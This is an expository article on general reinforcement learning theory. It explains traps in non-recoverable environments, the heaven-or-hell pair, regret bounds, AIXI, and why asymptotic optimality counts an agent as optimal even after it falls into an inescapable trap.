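# Non-recoverable environments and the limits of optimality guarantees for general reinforcement-learning agents

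## What is a non-recoverable environment?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Whatever it acts on is its environment. An environment is non-recoverable if some errors permanently reduce the reward the agent can obtain. For example, a robot might drive off a cliff and be wrecked. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) contrasts this robot with the Atari video games on which researchers were then testing their algorithms. An agent that loses an Atari game can play it again, so it has little reason to explore carefully, whereas the wrecked robot can't try again or learn from the fall.

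Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can recover from its mistakes. Its guarantees typically rely on the agent visiting every state of the environment many times, which is impossible if the agent can fall off a cliff and never get back up. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, remark that such assumptions fail in all but the simplest applications. An agent has to avoid some mistakes without ever having made them. People mostly manage this with the help of reflexes and upbringing, but an algorithm that starts with no knowledge of its surroundings has no such help.

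### The model of agent and environment

General reinforcement learning is the study of agents without the convenient assumptions common in reinforcement learning. Leike lists four of these assumptions and keeps only the last: the agent sees everything relevant to its decision, the environment has finitely many states, the agent can recover from any mistake, and a computer program could simulate the environment.

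At each time step $t$, the agent chooses an action $a_t$ from a finite set $\mathcal{A}$, and the environment then returns a percept $e_t = (o_t, r_t)$, consisting of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. For a robot, the actions are motor commands and data packets, and the observations are camera images and other sensor readings. The reward might come from a human supervisor, or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached some goal.

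Four terms recur throughout the theory:

- The history $h_{<t} = a_1e_1a_2e_2\dots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$ is the sequence of all actions and percepts before step $t$.
- A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability $\pi(a \mid h_{<t})$ of each next action, given the history.
- An environment $\nu$ is a rule that gives the probability $\nu(e \mid h_{<t}a_t)$ of each next percept, given the history and the latest action. The letter $\mu$ stands for the true environment, which the agent does not know.
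- A policy or an environment is deterministic if it always gives probability 1 to a single outcome.

Multiplying these probabilities step by step gives the probability of any history under a given policy in a given environment.

In this model, the agent interacts with the environment in one unbroken run without resets, so whatever it did at step 3 is still part of its history at step 3,000,000. Situations are not guaranteed to recur either, since the next percept may depend on the entire past. Aslanides (2016) notes in the thesis *AIXIJS* that any environment can be described using Markov states if the state includes enough of the past. In the extreme case, the state is the whole history. But the history grows at every step, so no state occurs twice, and an algorithm that needs many visits to each state can visit it at most once.

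The model also has an odd feature that matters for fatal mistakes, which is that the agent never dies. It stands outside the environment and goes on choosing actions after the robot has gone over the cliff. The actions just have no effect any more. One natural way to represent destruction is therefore a run of zero rewards that no action can interrupt. (Real agents are part of their surroundings, and Leike describes the theory of decisions for that case as underdeveloped.)

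### Value, and how far ahead it looks

The agent's goal is to collect reward, but a sum of infinitely many rewards can be infinite, and then it is useless for comparing policies. The usual remedy is a discount function, which gives each time step $k$ a weight $\gamma_k \geq 0$ such that all the weights together have a finite sum. Write $\Gamma_t = \gamma_t + \gamma_{t+1} + \gamma_{t+2} + \dots$ for the weight that still lies ahead at step $t$. The value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$, after history $h_{<t}$, is

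$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\left[\, \sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma_k r_k \;\middle|\; h_{<t} \right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}$ is the probability-weighted average over all futures that $\pi$ and $\nu$ can produce together from that history. The optimal value $V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$ is the highest value any policy achieves from the same history.

The factor $1/\Gamma_t$ keeps policies' values comparable in the limit, though it does not change which policy is best at any given time, since it scales every policy's value by the same amount. Rewards are at most 1, so the sum inside the brackets is at most $\Gamma_t$, which shrinks to zero because it is the tail of a convergent series. Without the factor, every policy's value would go to zero, and so would the gap between the best policy and the worst. A theorem that some agent's value converges to the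 optimal value would then hold for every agent, including one that does nothing. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) includes the factor for this reason.

Geometric discounting, the most common choice, sets $\gamma_k = \gamma^k$ for a fixed number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so the total weight on future rewards is $\Gamma_t = \gamma^t/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this weight is 99 at step 1 and about 0.0043 at step 1,000. Without normalisation, an agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step from step 1,000 on would have a value of about 0.0043 at that step, while an agent that receives no reward would have a value of 0. With normalisation, the two values are 1 and 0 at every step.

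How far ahead does such an agent look? Formally it looks ahead forever, but most of the weight lies in the near future. The effective horizon is the smallest number of steps that carries all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining weight:

$$H_t(\varepsilon) = \min\{\, k : \Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t \leq \varepsilon \,\}$$

For geometric discounting the ratio $\Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t$ is simply $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the task is to find the smallest $k$ for which $0.99^k \leq 0.01$. Taking logarithms gives $k \geq \ln 0.01/\ln 0.99 \approx 458.2$, so the effective horizon is 459 steps. Everything that happens after those 459 steps can change the value by at most 0.01. (Lattimore and Hutter define the horizon by the share of weight it covers, instead of the share it leaves over, so their formula looks slightly different.)

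The 459-step horizon does not depend on $t$, so a geometric discounter is as short-sighted at step one million as at step one. With the discount function $\gamma_k = 1/(k(k+1))$, however, the remaining weight is $\Gamma_t = 1/t$ and the horizon for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ is $99t$ steps, so the agent looks further ahead the longer it has been running. Lattimore and Hutter compare this to people, who generally become less myopic as they grow older.

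The horizon affects what counts as a serious mistake. Suppose an error at step one million leaves the agent with reward 0 for 1,000 steps and reward 1 forever after. Under the growing horizon, its value just after the error is about 0.999, so the error barely matters. Under geometric discounting with $\gamma = 0.99$, the value is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004, which is almost as bad as never getting reward again.

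### Traps, hell and heaven

A trap is a part of the environment that the agent cannot leave, and in which the achievable reward is lower than it was outside. The two extreme cases of inescapable parts are hell and heaven. Whatever the agent does, every later reward is 0 in hell and 1 in heaven. Heaven is not a trap, because entering it does not lower the achievable reward.

Most traps would be less extreme than hell. A region with no exit that gives a reward of 0.5 at every step is a trap for an agent that could have received 0.8 per step elsewhere, but it is the right place for an agent whose only alternative gave 0.3. Whether a region is a trap therefore depends on the alternatives the agent had when it entered. The agent may never learn what those were, because a steady reward of 0.5 carries no information about the rewards available outside the region.

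An agent that is not in a trap can also collect 0.5 forever if its policy never tries an available exit. The agent's own value is then low, but the optimal value from its history is still high, and a better policy would fix the problem at any time. In a trap, the optimal value itself has dropped. In hell it has dropped to 0, so every policy there has value 0 and is therefore optimal.

Roughly, an environment is recoverable if losses of this second kind fade over time. In such an environment, the optimal value after any past behaviour approaches the optimal value after optimal past behaviour.

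### Which Markov decision processes allow permanent loss

Most results in reinforcement learning concern a much narrower kind of environment, the Markov decision process (MDP). In an MDP, the latest observation is called the state. Given the state and the next action, the rest of the history makes no difference to what follows. MDPs with finitely many states can be classified by which states the agent can reach from which others. An example with four rooms, A, B, C and D, illustrates the classes.

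- In an ergodic MDP, every policy leads from every state to every other in finite expected time. Let the rooms form a one-way ring, A to B to C to D and back to A. The action "walk" moves the agent to the next room, and the action "dawdle" moves it there with probability 1/2 and otherwise leaves it where it is. Whatever the agent does, it keeps going round. Even an agent that always dawdles needs only six steps, on average, to get to the room furthest ahead.
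- In a communicating MDP, some policy leads from any given state to any other. Keep the ring but replace "dawdle" with "stay". Now the agent can sit in a worthless room forever, if that is what its policy tells it to do. The way out remains open, though, and no room is ever more than three steps off.
- In a weakly communicating MDP, there may also be states that the agent is bound to leave for good under every policy, while the remaining states communicate with each other. Let A be an entrance hall from which both actions lead to B, and let B, C and D form a ring with "walk" and "stay". The agent will never see A again, but no policy could have kept it there. If one of the actions in A pays 1 and the other 0, the wrong choice costs one unit of reward, once.
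- In a multichain MDP, under at least one policy, the states contain two or more separate groups that the agent never leaves once it is inside. Let "walk" lead from A to B and "jump" lead from A to D. Rooms B and C lead only to each other and pay 0.8 on each step. Room D leads only back to D and pays 0.3. An agent that jumps loses 0.5 per step, forever.

Of these examples, only the multichain one contains a trap, but the classes overlap. The communicating ring is also multichain by the definition just given, because an agent that always chooses "stay" splits it into four separate rooms, yet it has no traps. Permanent loss is possible in a finite MDP only if the MDP is not weakly communicating. Every such MDP is multichain, but some multichain MDPs, such as the ring, are weakly communicating. Even in an MDP that is not weakly communicating, whether anything is lost depends on the rewards.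 If D gave a reward of 0.8 like the other rooms, the jump would be harmless.

Authors also use these terms differently. Leike applies "weakly communicating" to the class that the MDP literature calls communicating. Aslanides informally explains ergodicity as the absence of traps, which fairly describes the assumption's purpose, but the communicating ring has no traps and is not ergodic. Ergodicity requires that the agent reach every state whatever policy it follows, while safety from permanent loss requires only that a good policy can still get the agent back.

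### Why a universal agent cannot rule traps out

Studying only environments without traps would avoid the problem. This may be reasonable for a narrow task, but it is harder to defend for an agent meant to learn any task. Such an agent needs a very large class of candidate environments, usually the class of all computable ones. An environment is computable if a program can calculate the probability of each next percept from the history and the latest action. Lattimore and Hutter argue for this class on the hypothesis that the physical universe is computable, perhaps with access to random noise. If so, the class contains every environment an agent could meet.

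The class of computable environments also includes hell, where the reward is 0 at every step. The program for hell is about as simple as a program can be, and so is the corresponding program for heaven. Traps that depend on the agent's choice need programs only a little longer. In one proof, Leike constructs an environment that replays a fixed finite history, after which every later reward is 1 if the agent's next action is one particular action and 0 otherwise. This environment is computable because it needs only a finite table and a single branch. It also needs only finitely many states, some of them hidden from the agent, so restricting the class to finite-state environments does not exclude traps either.

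The construction works for any finite history and any action. Even after an agent has run for a million uneventful steps, each of its available actions has some computable environment that would have produced exactly the same percepts so far and sends the agent to hell if it takes that action next. The agent cannot rule out such an environment from experience, however long it has run. It can at most consider the environment improbable, which requires a prior judgement about which environments are likely.

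Bayesian agents make this judgement explicit. They start with a prior, which gives each environment $\nu$ in a class $\mathcal{M}$ a positive weight $w(\nu)$, and they predict with the weighted average of all the environments in the class, the Bayesian mixture $\xi$:

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$$

In this formula, $a_{1:t}$ stands for the first $t$ actions and $e_{1:t}$ for the first $t$ percepts. $\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$ is the probability that environment $\nu$ produces those percepts if the agent takes those actions. The double bar marks the actions as inputs, so $\nu$ assigns them no probability. As the history grows, the weights shift towards the environments that assigned high probability to the percepts that occurred.

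AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the agent that plans as well as possible in such a mixture over all computable environments:

$$a_t \in \arg\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} V^{*}_{\xi}(h_{<t}a), \qquad \text{where } w(\nu) \propto 2^{-K(\nu)}$$

The term $V^{*}_{\xi}(h_{<t}a)$ is the optimal value after history $h_{<t}$ and action $a$, calculated as if the mixture $\xi$ were the true environment. The operator $\arg\max$ selects the actions with the highest value, and AIXI takes one of them. $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\nu$ on a fixed universal computer, so each additional bit halves an environment's prior weight. Simpler environments therefore start with more weight, but no environment starts at zero.

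AIXI's class of environments is somewhat wider than the class of computable environments. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) include all environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, including some in which the percepts may stop. The wider class contains all the traps of the narrower one. AIXI is incomputable and serves as an ideal against which to judge practical agents.

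A simple example shows how AIXI accounts for a possible trap. Suppose only two environments still have any weight. In one, with weight 0.4, a door leads to heaven (reward 1 per step), and in the other, with weight 0.6, it leads to hell (reward 0). Staying outside gives a reward of 0.5 per step in both. In the mixture, opening the door has value $0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0 = 0.4$, which is less than 0.5, so the agent stays outside. If the weights were swapped, it would go in. The decision depends on the weights, which may be based on little besides the prior until an agent opens the door.

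### Regret

Regret measures how much reward an agent has forgone since the beginning. It is the expected reward of the best policy that knows the environment, minus the expected reward of the agent's own policy, over the first $m$ steps:

$$R_m(\pi, \mu) = \sup_{\pi'}\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t\right] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t\right]$$

The symbol $\sup_{\pi'}$ means the highest result over all policies $\pi'$. Rewards are not discounted here, so a reward at step 10,000 counts as much as one at step 1. Regret is never negative, since the agent's own policy is among those in the comparison. Regret is sublinear if the average loss per step, $R_m/m$, goes to zero as $m$ grows. Leike calls a class of problems learnable if some algorithm guarantees sublinear regret on it.

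The four-room examples show how a trap affects regret. In the communicating ring, suppose that room C gives a reward of 1 and the other rooms give 0, and that an agent starting in A wastes 100 steps there before moving to C and staying. Its regret rises to 100 and stays there, so its average loss is 0.01 per step after 10,000 steps and keeps falling. In the multichain example, an agent that starts in A and jumps to D on its first move has a regret of $0.5m$ after $m$ steps. After 10,000 steps its regret is 5,000, and its average loss remains 0.5 per step however long it runs.

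Known regret bounds for MDPs reflect the same difference. Leike cites a bound by Peter Auer and colleagues that grows with the square root of the number of steps, so it is sublinear, but it is also proportional to the diameter of the MDP. The diameter is the average number of steps the agent needs to get from one state to another under the best policy, for the pair of states where this number is largest. In the communicating ring it is 3. In the multichain example no policy leads from D to any other state, so the diameter is infinite and the bound places no limit on regret.

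An agent's regret can also keep growing while its value is optimal. Once the agent is in D, every policy earns 0.3 per step, so its value equals the optimal value from that point, but its regret grows by 0.5 with every step. Asymptotic optimality, the other main standard for general agents, is defined in terms of value from the agent's own history, so it counts no loss in D.

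## Why can no agent be guaranteed to do well in every environment?

Two environments can look identical until the agent makes a choice that it can't reverse. The agent can rely only on its history, so it chooses the same way in both. If the right choice in one environment is the wrong choice in the other, the agent chooses wrongly in at least one of them. Marcus Hutter described a simple pair of such environments in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), and researchers still use it to explain why a guarantee of low regret requires assumptions about the environment.

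### The heaven-or-hell pair

The agent has two actions, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and only its first choice matters. In environment $\mu_1$, $\alpha$ leads to hell and $\beta$ leads to heaven. In environment $\mu_2$, $\alpha$ leads to heaven and $\beta$ leads to hell. From the first step on, the agent receives a reward of 0 per step in hell and 1 per step in heaven. The optimal policy for either environment collects a total reward of $m$ in $m$ steps.

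A deterministic policy begins with either $\alpha$ or $\beta$, and nothing it does afterwards has any effect. Leike, who takes the example from a 2005 book by Hutter, gives the regret after $m$ steps:

| First action | Regret in $\mu_1$ | Regret in $\mu_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | $m$ | $0$ |
| $\beta$ | $0$ | $m$ |

Each choice is optimal in one environment and the worst possible in the other, where the agent's average loss stays at 1 per step no matter how long it runs.

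Choosing at random helps only a little. If the agent takes $\alpha$ with probability $q$, its expected regret is $qm$ in $\mu_1$ and $(1-q)m$ in $\mu_2$. These add up to $m$, so the larger is at least $m/2$. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the minimax optimal policy for a class of models as the one with the smallest worst-case regret. For the heaven-or-hell pair, that policy is a fair coin toss, with an expected regret of $m/2$ in both environments. This is an average over coin tosses, and in any single run the agent still loses either $m$ or nothing.

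The same number appears when the environment is chosen at random. Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes*, consider an agent that knows everything about the problem except which of two actions is right. If both actions are equally likely to be right, every algorithm has an expected regret of at least $m/2$.

### Why a more capable agent does no better

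The agent's design affects this result only through $q$, the probability that its policy gives to $\alpha$ before the agent has seen anything. This probability is the same in $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ because the history is empty in both. More computation might change $q$, but it can't make $q$ depend on which environment is the true one. More memory can't either, because the agent has no observations to store yet.

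A different prior only changes which environment the agent does badly in. A Bayesian agent that gives $\mu_2$ a weight of 0.9 takes $\alpha$. It has no regret if $\mu_2$ is the true environment and a regret of $m$ if $\mu_1$ is. With the weights reversed, it takes $\beta$ and has a regret of $m$ in $\mu_2$ and none in $\mu_1$. The agent does well if its prior favors the true environment, but the guarantee was supposed to hold in both. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, accepts that AIXI can't be expected to come close to the best achievable reward in both environments, because no single policy can.

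Letting the agent put off the choice doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a third action, "wait", pays 0.5 and leaves the choice open. Each step of waiting adds 0.5 to the agent's regret in both environments. Once it has chosen, each step adds 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. Either way, the two regrets grow by a total of 1 per step, so they again add up to $m$ and the larger is at least $m/2$. An agent that waits forever is certain to avoid hell, but its regret is $m/2$ in both environments. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes the general dilemma, in which an untried action might lead to disaster or to paradise, so the agent can't risk either taking it or ignoring it.

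### The same choice without a trap

Now let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the levers of a two-armed bandit, a slot machine on which each pull affects only the immediate reward. In one environment $\alpha$ always gives a reward of 0 and $\beta$ always gives 1, and in the other the rewards are reversed. As in the heaven-or-hell pair, the agent can't know at first which environment it is in, so whichever lever it pulls first is wrong in one of them. But if it receives 0, it can pull the other lever from then on, which keeps its regret to at most 1 however long it runs.

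So the agent's initial ignorance isn't enough to produce linear regret. The heaven-or-hell argument also requires that one wrong action cause a loss at every later step. This doesn't happen in the bandit, because a wrong pull leaves the agent with the same options as before. If the levers pay out at random, the agent needs more pulls to tell them apart, but its average loss per step still goes to zero. Leike gives the worst-case regret for $k$ levers after $m$ steps as on the order of $\sqrt{km}$. Ignoring constants, that is about 141 for two levers after 10,000 steps and about 1,414 after a million, so the average loss per step falls from 0.014 to 0.0014.

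Regret can be very large even without a trap. Hutter describes environments with many actions, exactly one of which gives a reward of 1 while the rest give 0. The agent can only try them one by one. If there are $N$ candidates for the right action, then for any fixed order of trying them, there is an environment in which the agent fails $N-1$ times before it succeeds. With $N = 2^{20}$, or about a million, it may receive no reward in its first million steps, so over a lifetime of 10,000 steps it may do as badly as an agent in hell. Unlike in hell, its regret stops growing once it finds the right action. Sublinear regret is therefore achievable, though the guarantee may be useless to an agent that doesn't run for long enough.

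The problem is even milder if the agent's actions don't influence what happens next. In sequence prediction, the agent guesses the next symbol and receives a reward if it is right, but the sequence continues the same way whatever it guesses. Hutter calls such environments passive. For sequence prediction, there is a universal policy that does nearly as well as one that knows the true environment, and Hutter expects the same for passive environments in general.

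### What "not learnable" means

The heaven-or-hell pair is not learnable in Leike's sense, because no algorithm guarantees sublinear regret on it. The same is true of any class that contains the pair, such as the class of all computable environments, because a guarantee for that class would also hold for the pair.

After the first reward, the agent knows which environment it is in and can predict every later reward correctly, but it is too late to use this knowledge. Learnability is a property of classes of environments, and a class with only one environment is always learnable in principle. For example, if the class contains only $\mu_1$, the policy that always takes $\beta$ has no regret.

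*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state that, once reached, forces the agent's regret to grow at least linearly. In Kosoy's example, the agent starts in a good state, where action $a$ gives a reward of 1 per step for as long as the agent keeps taking it, but taking action $b$ even once leads to a reward of 0 forever. In a second environment the two actions swap roles, and every algorithm has linear regret in at least one of the two environments.

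There is also a Bayesian version of the result, in which the agent only has to do well on average over a prior. Kosoy measures regret with geometric discounting, normalised to lie between 0 and 1, and asks whether it goes to zero as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1, which means that the agent cares about an ever longer future. The average of this regret over the prior is the Bayesian regret. If the prior gives weight $w$ to $\mu_1$ and $1-w$ to $\mu_2$, an agent that takes $\alpha$ with probability $q$ has a Bayesian regret of

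$$w\,q + (1-w)(1-q) \;\geq\; \min(w,\, 1-w)$$

The discount factor doesn't appear in this formula because hell has value 0 and heaven has value 1 whatever $\gamma$ is. With equal weights, every policy has a Bayesian regret of 1/2. In the two-armed bandit with fixed rewards and equal weights, the agent's first pull is wrong with probability 1/2, and a wrong pull reduces the value by only $1-\gamma$, the weight of one step. The Bayesian regret is therefore $(1-\gamma)/2$, which is 0.005 for $\gamma = 0.99$ and 0.0005 for $\gamma = 0.999$.

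A prior is unlearnable if no algorithm's Bayesian regret goes to zero in this limit, and priors that contain traps are generally unlearnable. But if every environment in the prior has its trap behind the same action, the agent can avoid the trap by never taking that action. Other priors with traps are learnable because the agent can find out where the traps are through safe experiments.

Even under an unlearnable prior, some policies are better than others. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) splits expected regret into how far the policy falls short of the best policy for the whole mixture and an "irreducible regret" that remains even for that best policy. Irreducible regret can arise when the policy can't observe which environment it is in. With a weight of 0.9 on $\mu_2$, the best policy takes $\alpha$ and has Bayesian regret of 0.1, all irreducible. A policy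 that takes $\beta$ has Bayesian regret of 0.9, of which 0.8 is avoidable.

Regret also depends on what information can be used to choose the ideal policy. In a single environment, a fair coin tossed out of sight just after the agent's first move could decide whether $\alpha$ or $\beta$ led to heaven. The best policy for this environment can be chosen using the coin's odds but not its outcome, so its expected reward is 0.5 per step, the same as every other policy's. Every agent therefore has zero regret, although each goes to hell half the time, as it would under the even prior over $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. Under that prior, the agent has regret because it is compared with a policy chosen with knowledge of which action is right.

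### How far the argument reaches

The argument shows that every agent does badly in some environment, which may differ from agent to agent. Neither $\mu_1$ nor $\mu_2$ is bad for every agent, because each has a trivial policy that does perfectly.

The argument also doesn't show that all agents are equally good. If we add a third action to the pair that leads to hell in both environments, a policy that starts with this action has a regret of $m$ in both. A policy that starts with $\alpha$ or $\beta$ is therefore better in one environment and no worse in the other. Outside the pair, an agent that ignores its rewards can have linear regret even on a two-armed bandit, where an agent that learns does well.

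An agent can still avoid some traps. The argument applies only when both environments belong to the class and the agent can't tell them apart before it chooses. If $\mu_2$ is not in the class, an agent that starts with $\beta$ never goes to hell. If both are in the class but a truthful sign at the start shows which action leads to heaven, an agent that follows the sign has no regret in either environment.

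Real environments are often more like the version with the sign. A cliff is visible from a distance, and a hot stove gives off heat before anyone touches it. But the agent still has to know what the warning means. For every environment with a truthful sign, the class of all computable environments contains another with the same sign and the outcomes reversed. The agent can't distinguish the two before it chooses, so the argument about the original pair applies here too. A long record of truthful signs doesn't change this, since no finite history rules out the possibility that the next action leads to a trap.

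The reply therefore also assumes that what the agent has observed is a reliable guide to which untried actions are fatal. One can build this in by leaving the misleading environments out of the class or by giving them very little prior weight. Plaut and colleagues use a version they call local generalization, in which the agent can transfer what it knows from one state to similar states, though less reliably the less similar they are. Training in a simulator requires a comparable assumption, that whatever is fatal in reality is also fatal in the simulation. Kosoy is concerned with cases where this can fail, such as surgery or controlling a spaceship, because the simulation doesn't capture every detail of the physical world.

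Expected regret can remain linear in $m$ even when the warning is very reliable. Suppose that the sign is right with probability 0.99 in both environments and that the agent sees it only once. An agent that follows the sign goes to hell with probability 0.01, so its expected regret is $0.01m$, which is much less than $m/2$.

An agent can do better with repeated warnings. Suppose it can wait, at a reward of 0, while it reads a series of independent signs, each of which is right with probability 0.9. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that most of the first 31 signs are wrong is less than $e^{-0.32 \times 31}$, or about 0.00005. An agent that knows it will run for 10,000 steps can read 31 signs and then follow the majority. It loses a reward of 31 by waiting, and the remaining risk of hell adds less than 1 to its expected loss, so its expected regret is below 32. If it reads a few more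 signs for longer runs, its average loss per step goes to zero as the length of the run grows.

This only works if the agent knows roughly how long it will run. A single policy meant for runs of every length must either wait forever, losing 1 per step, or commit after some finite series of signs. Any such series has a positive probability in both environments, so in one of them the policy has a fixed positive chance of going to hell, and its regret is linear. Kosoy's algorithm is similarly limited because its settings depend on the discount factor and must be chosen in advance.

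Kosoy concludes that traps can't be overcome without prior knowledge of the environment, but doesn't regard having that knowledge as a very strong assumption, since people already have it for any task that a person can do. The difficulty is getting it into the algorithm, because much of it is intuitive and hard to specify mathematically.

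## What does asymptotic optimality promise, and what does it overlook?

No agent can guarantee low regret in every computable environment. An agent might still achieve asymptotic optimality, the weaker guarantee that it will eventually act as well as possible from whatever position it has reached. Lattimore and Hutter proposed two versions, and Leike and colleagues work mainly with a third.

### Three versions of the definition

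All three versions concern the gap between the best value available and the value of the agent's own policy:

$$\Delta_t = V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})$$

Both values start from $h_{<t}$, the history that the agent has produced by following $\pi$ in the true environment $\mu$. The gap lies between 0 and 1, and it is 0 if no other policy would do better from that point on. A policy is asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if the gap vanishes in every environment of the class. The versions differ in what "vanishes" means:

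- Strong asymptotic optimality: $\Delta_t \to 0$ with probability 1.
- Asymptotic optimality in mean: $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}[\Delta_t] \to 0$.
- Weak asymptotic optimality: $\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} \Delta_k \to 0$ with probability 1.

A strongly optimal policy is also weakly optimal and optimal in mean. If the gap between the policy's value and the optimal value goes to zero, so does the gap's running average, and because the gap never exceeds 1, its expectation goes to zero too. But neither weak optimality nor optimality in mean implies the other, as Leike and colleagues point out. This can be seen in a two-armed bandit where one lever always gives a reward of 1, the other always gives 0, and the agent discounts geometrically.

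Suppose the agent pulls the bad lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the good lever at all other steps. The gap is at least $1-\gamma$ at every bad pull, however late it comes, so the policy isn't optimal in mean. However, each bad pull adds at most 1 to the sum of all the gaps, and the first 1,048,576 steps include only 21 bad pulls. The average gap over those steps is at most about 0.00002, and it keeps falling toward 0 as the steps continue, so the policy is weakly optimal.

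The opposite case arises when the run is divided into blocks that double in length and, at the start of the $n$-th block, the agent decides with probability $1/n$ to pull the bad lever for the whole block. The probability of a bad pull falls to zero, so this policy is optimal in mean. But the sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ is infinite, so with probability 1 the agent pulls the bad lever throughout infinitely many blocks. Each block makes up about half of the run up to its end, so the average gap is about 1/2 or more at the end of every such block, and the policy isn't weakly optimal.

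Optimality in mean implies that the expected average gap goes to zero, so a high average gap is very unlikely at any given time late in a run. The average gap may still become high again and again, which only the weak version rules out.

Both versions allow infinitely many serious mistakes. Lattimore and Hutter introduced the average because they think an agent can't learn the true environment without making serious errors a vanishing fraction of the time. They could have required the number of errors to grow more slowly than $\log n$, for example, but they chose the weakest standard of this form that made sense to them.

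None of the versions limits how long the gap takes to become small. Leike compares optimality in mean with the "probably approximately correct" guarantees common in learning theory. Under optimality in mean, for any $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, the probability that the gap exceeds $\varepsilon$ eventually falls below $\delta$. A standard guarantee of this kind would also limit the number of steps this takes, but Leike considers such a limit impossible in general environments.

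### Optimal in hell

Consider an agent that goes to hell on its first move in the heaven-or-hell pair. Before the move, the optimal value is 1 and the agent's value is 0, so $\Delta_1 = 1$. From step 2 on, both values are 0, so the gap is 0. The agent is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal, and so is every other policy on this pair.

Regret includes losses from the start, so it leads to the opposite conclusion. After $m$ steps the agent's regret is $m$, while its average gap is only $1/m$.

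Lattimore and Hutter write, immediately after their definition, that an agent counts as optimal even if it actively pursues a policy that leads it into a hell from which it can't escape. They regard this problem as a seemingly unavoidable consequence of learning in non-ergodic environments, and they note that "probably approximately correct" algorithms for arbitrary finite MDPs have it too. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, give the example of an agent that "commits suicide" on the first step and receives a reward of 0 from then on. They call this agent asymptotically optimal but "not very useful". They still defend the standard, arguing that we can ask an agent to make the best of its situation even where we can't guarantee bounded regret.

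Every agent suffers large losses in some computable environment, so any standard an agent can meet must either disregard some of those losses or not require success in every environment. Asymptotic optimality disregards some of the losses. Lattimore and Hutter are right that this is unavoidable for standards that cover all computable environments, but a standard could instead cover fewer environments.

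The loss can be gradual. On a hypothetical farm, "harvest" gives a reward equal to the current yield, which starts at 1, while "burn" gives no reward and permanently cuts the yield by a tenth. An agent that burns at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has burned 21 times after about a million steps, reducing the yield to 0.11. The optimal value from the agent's history is the current yield. As this goes to zero, so does the gap between it and the agent's value. The agent is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal in this environment, even though it would have received 1 at every step if it had never burned anything.

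An agent can't rely on ruining itself to meet the standard, though, because ruin is impossible in many environments. If an agent keeps pulling the bad lever on the two-armed bandit, its gap stays at 1 forever. The standard still requires an agent to learn in every environment where learning can improve its future reward.

The standard also allows an agent to be arbitrarily lazy for any finite number of steps, as Leike remarks. For example, an agent that wastes its first trillion steps and then acts perfectly meets the strong version. Leike sees a tension here, since discounting gives priority to the near future while asymptotic optimality concerns only the distant future.

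### What no deterministic policy can achieve

Lattimore and Hutter studied the class of all deterministic computable environments and proved three negative results about it:

- If a program can compute the discount function, no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal.
- No computable policy is weakly asymptotically optimal.
- With the discount function $\gamma_k = 1/(k(k+1))$, no policy at all is weakly asymptotically optimal, computable or not.

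The proof about strong optimality uses an agent with two actions, "up" and "down". In environment $\mu$, "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. The optimal policy always plays "up" and has value 1/2. The value of a strongly optimal policy $\pi$ must approach 1/2, which limits how often $\pi$ can try "down".

Under geometric discounting with $\gamma = 0.99$, the next 29 steps carry just over a quarter of the remaining discount weight. If $\pi$ plays "down" for 29 steps in a row, its value at the start of the run is at most $\frac{1}{2} \times 0.99^{29}$, or about 0.374, so the gap is at least 0.126. If this happened infinitely often, the gap wouldn't go to zero. So after some time $T$, $\pi$ never plays "down" 29 times in a row.

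Lattimore and Hutter now construct a second environment, $\nu$, which is identical to $\mu$ until $T$. After $T$, "up" still gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0, except that once the agent has played "down" 29 times in a row, "down" gives 1 from then on. The policy $\pi$ never completes such a run, so it receives the same percepts in $\nu$ as in $\mu$ and behaves in the same way. Its value never exceeds 1/2. A policy that always plays "down" receives 1 on every step after the first 29, so its value is $0.99^{29}$, or about 0.747. The gap is at least 0.247 at every step after $T$, so $\pi$ isn't strongly optimal in $\nu$.

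For other discount functions, the run must be long enough to cover a quarter of the remaining weight. The discount function must be computable so that a program can calculate this length and $\nu$ belongs to the class.

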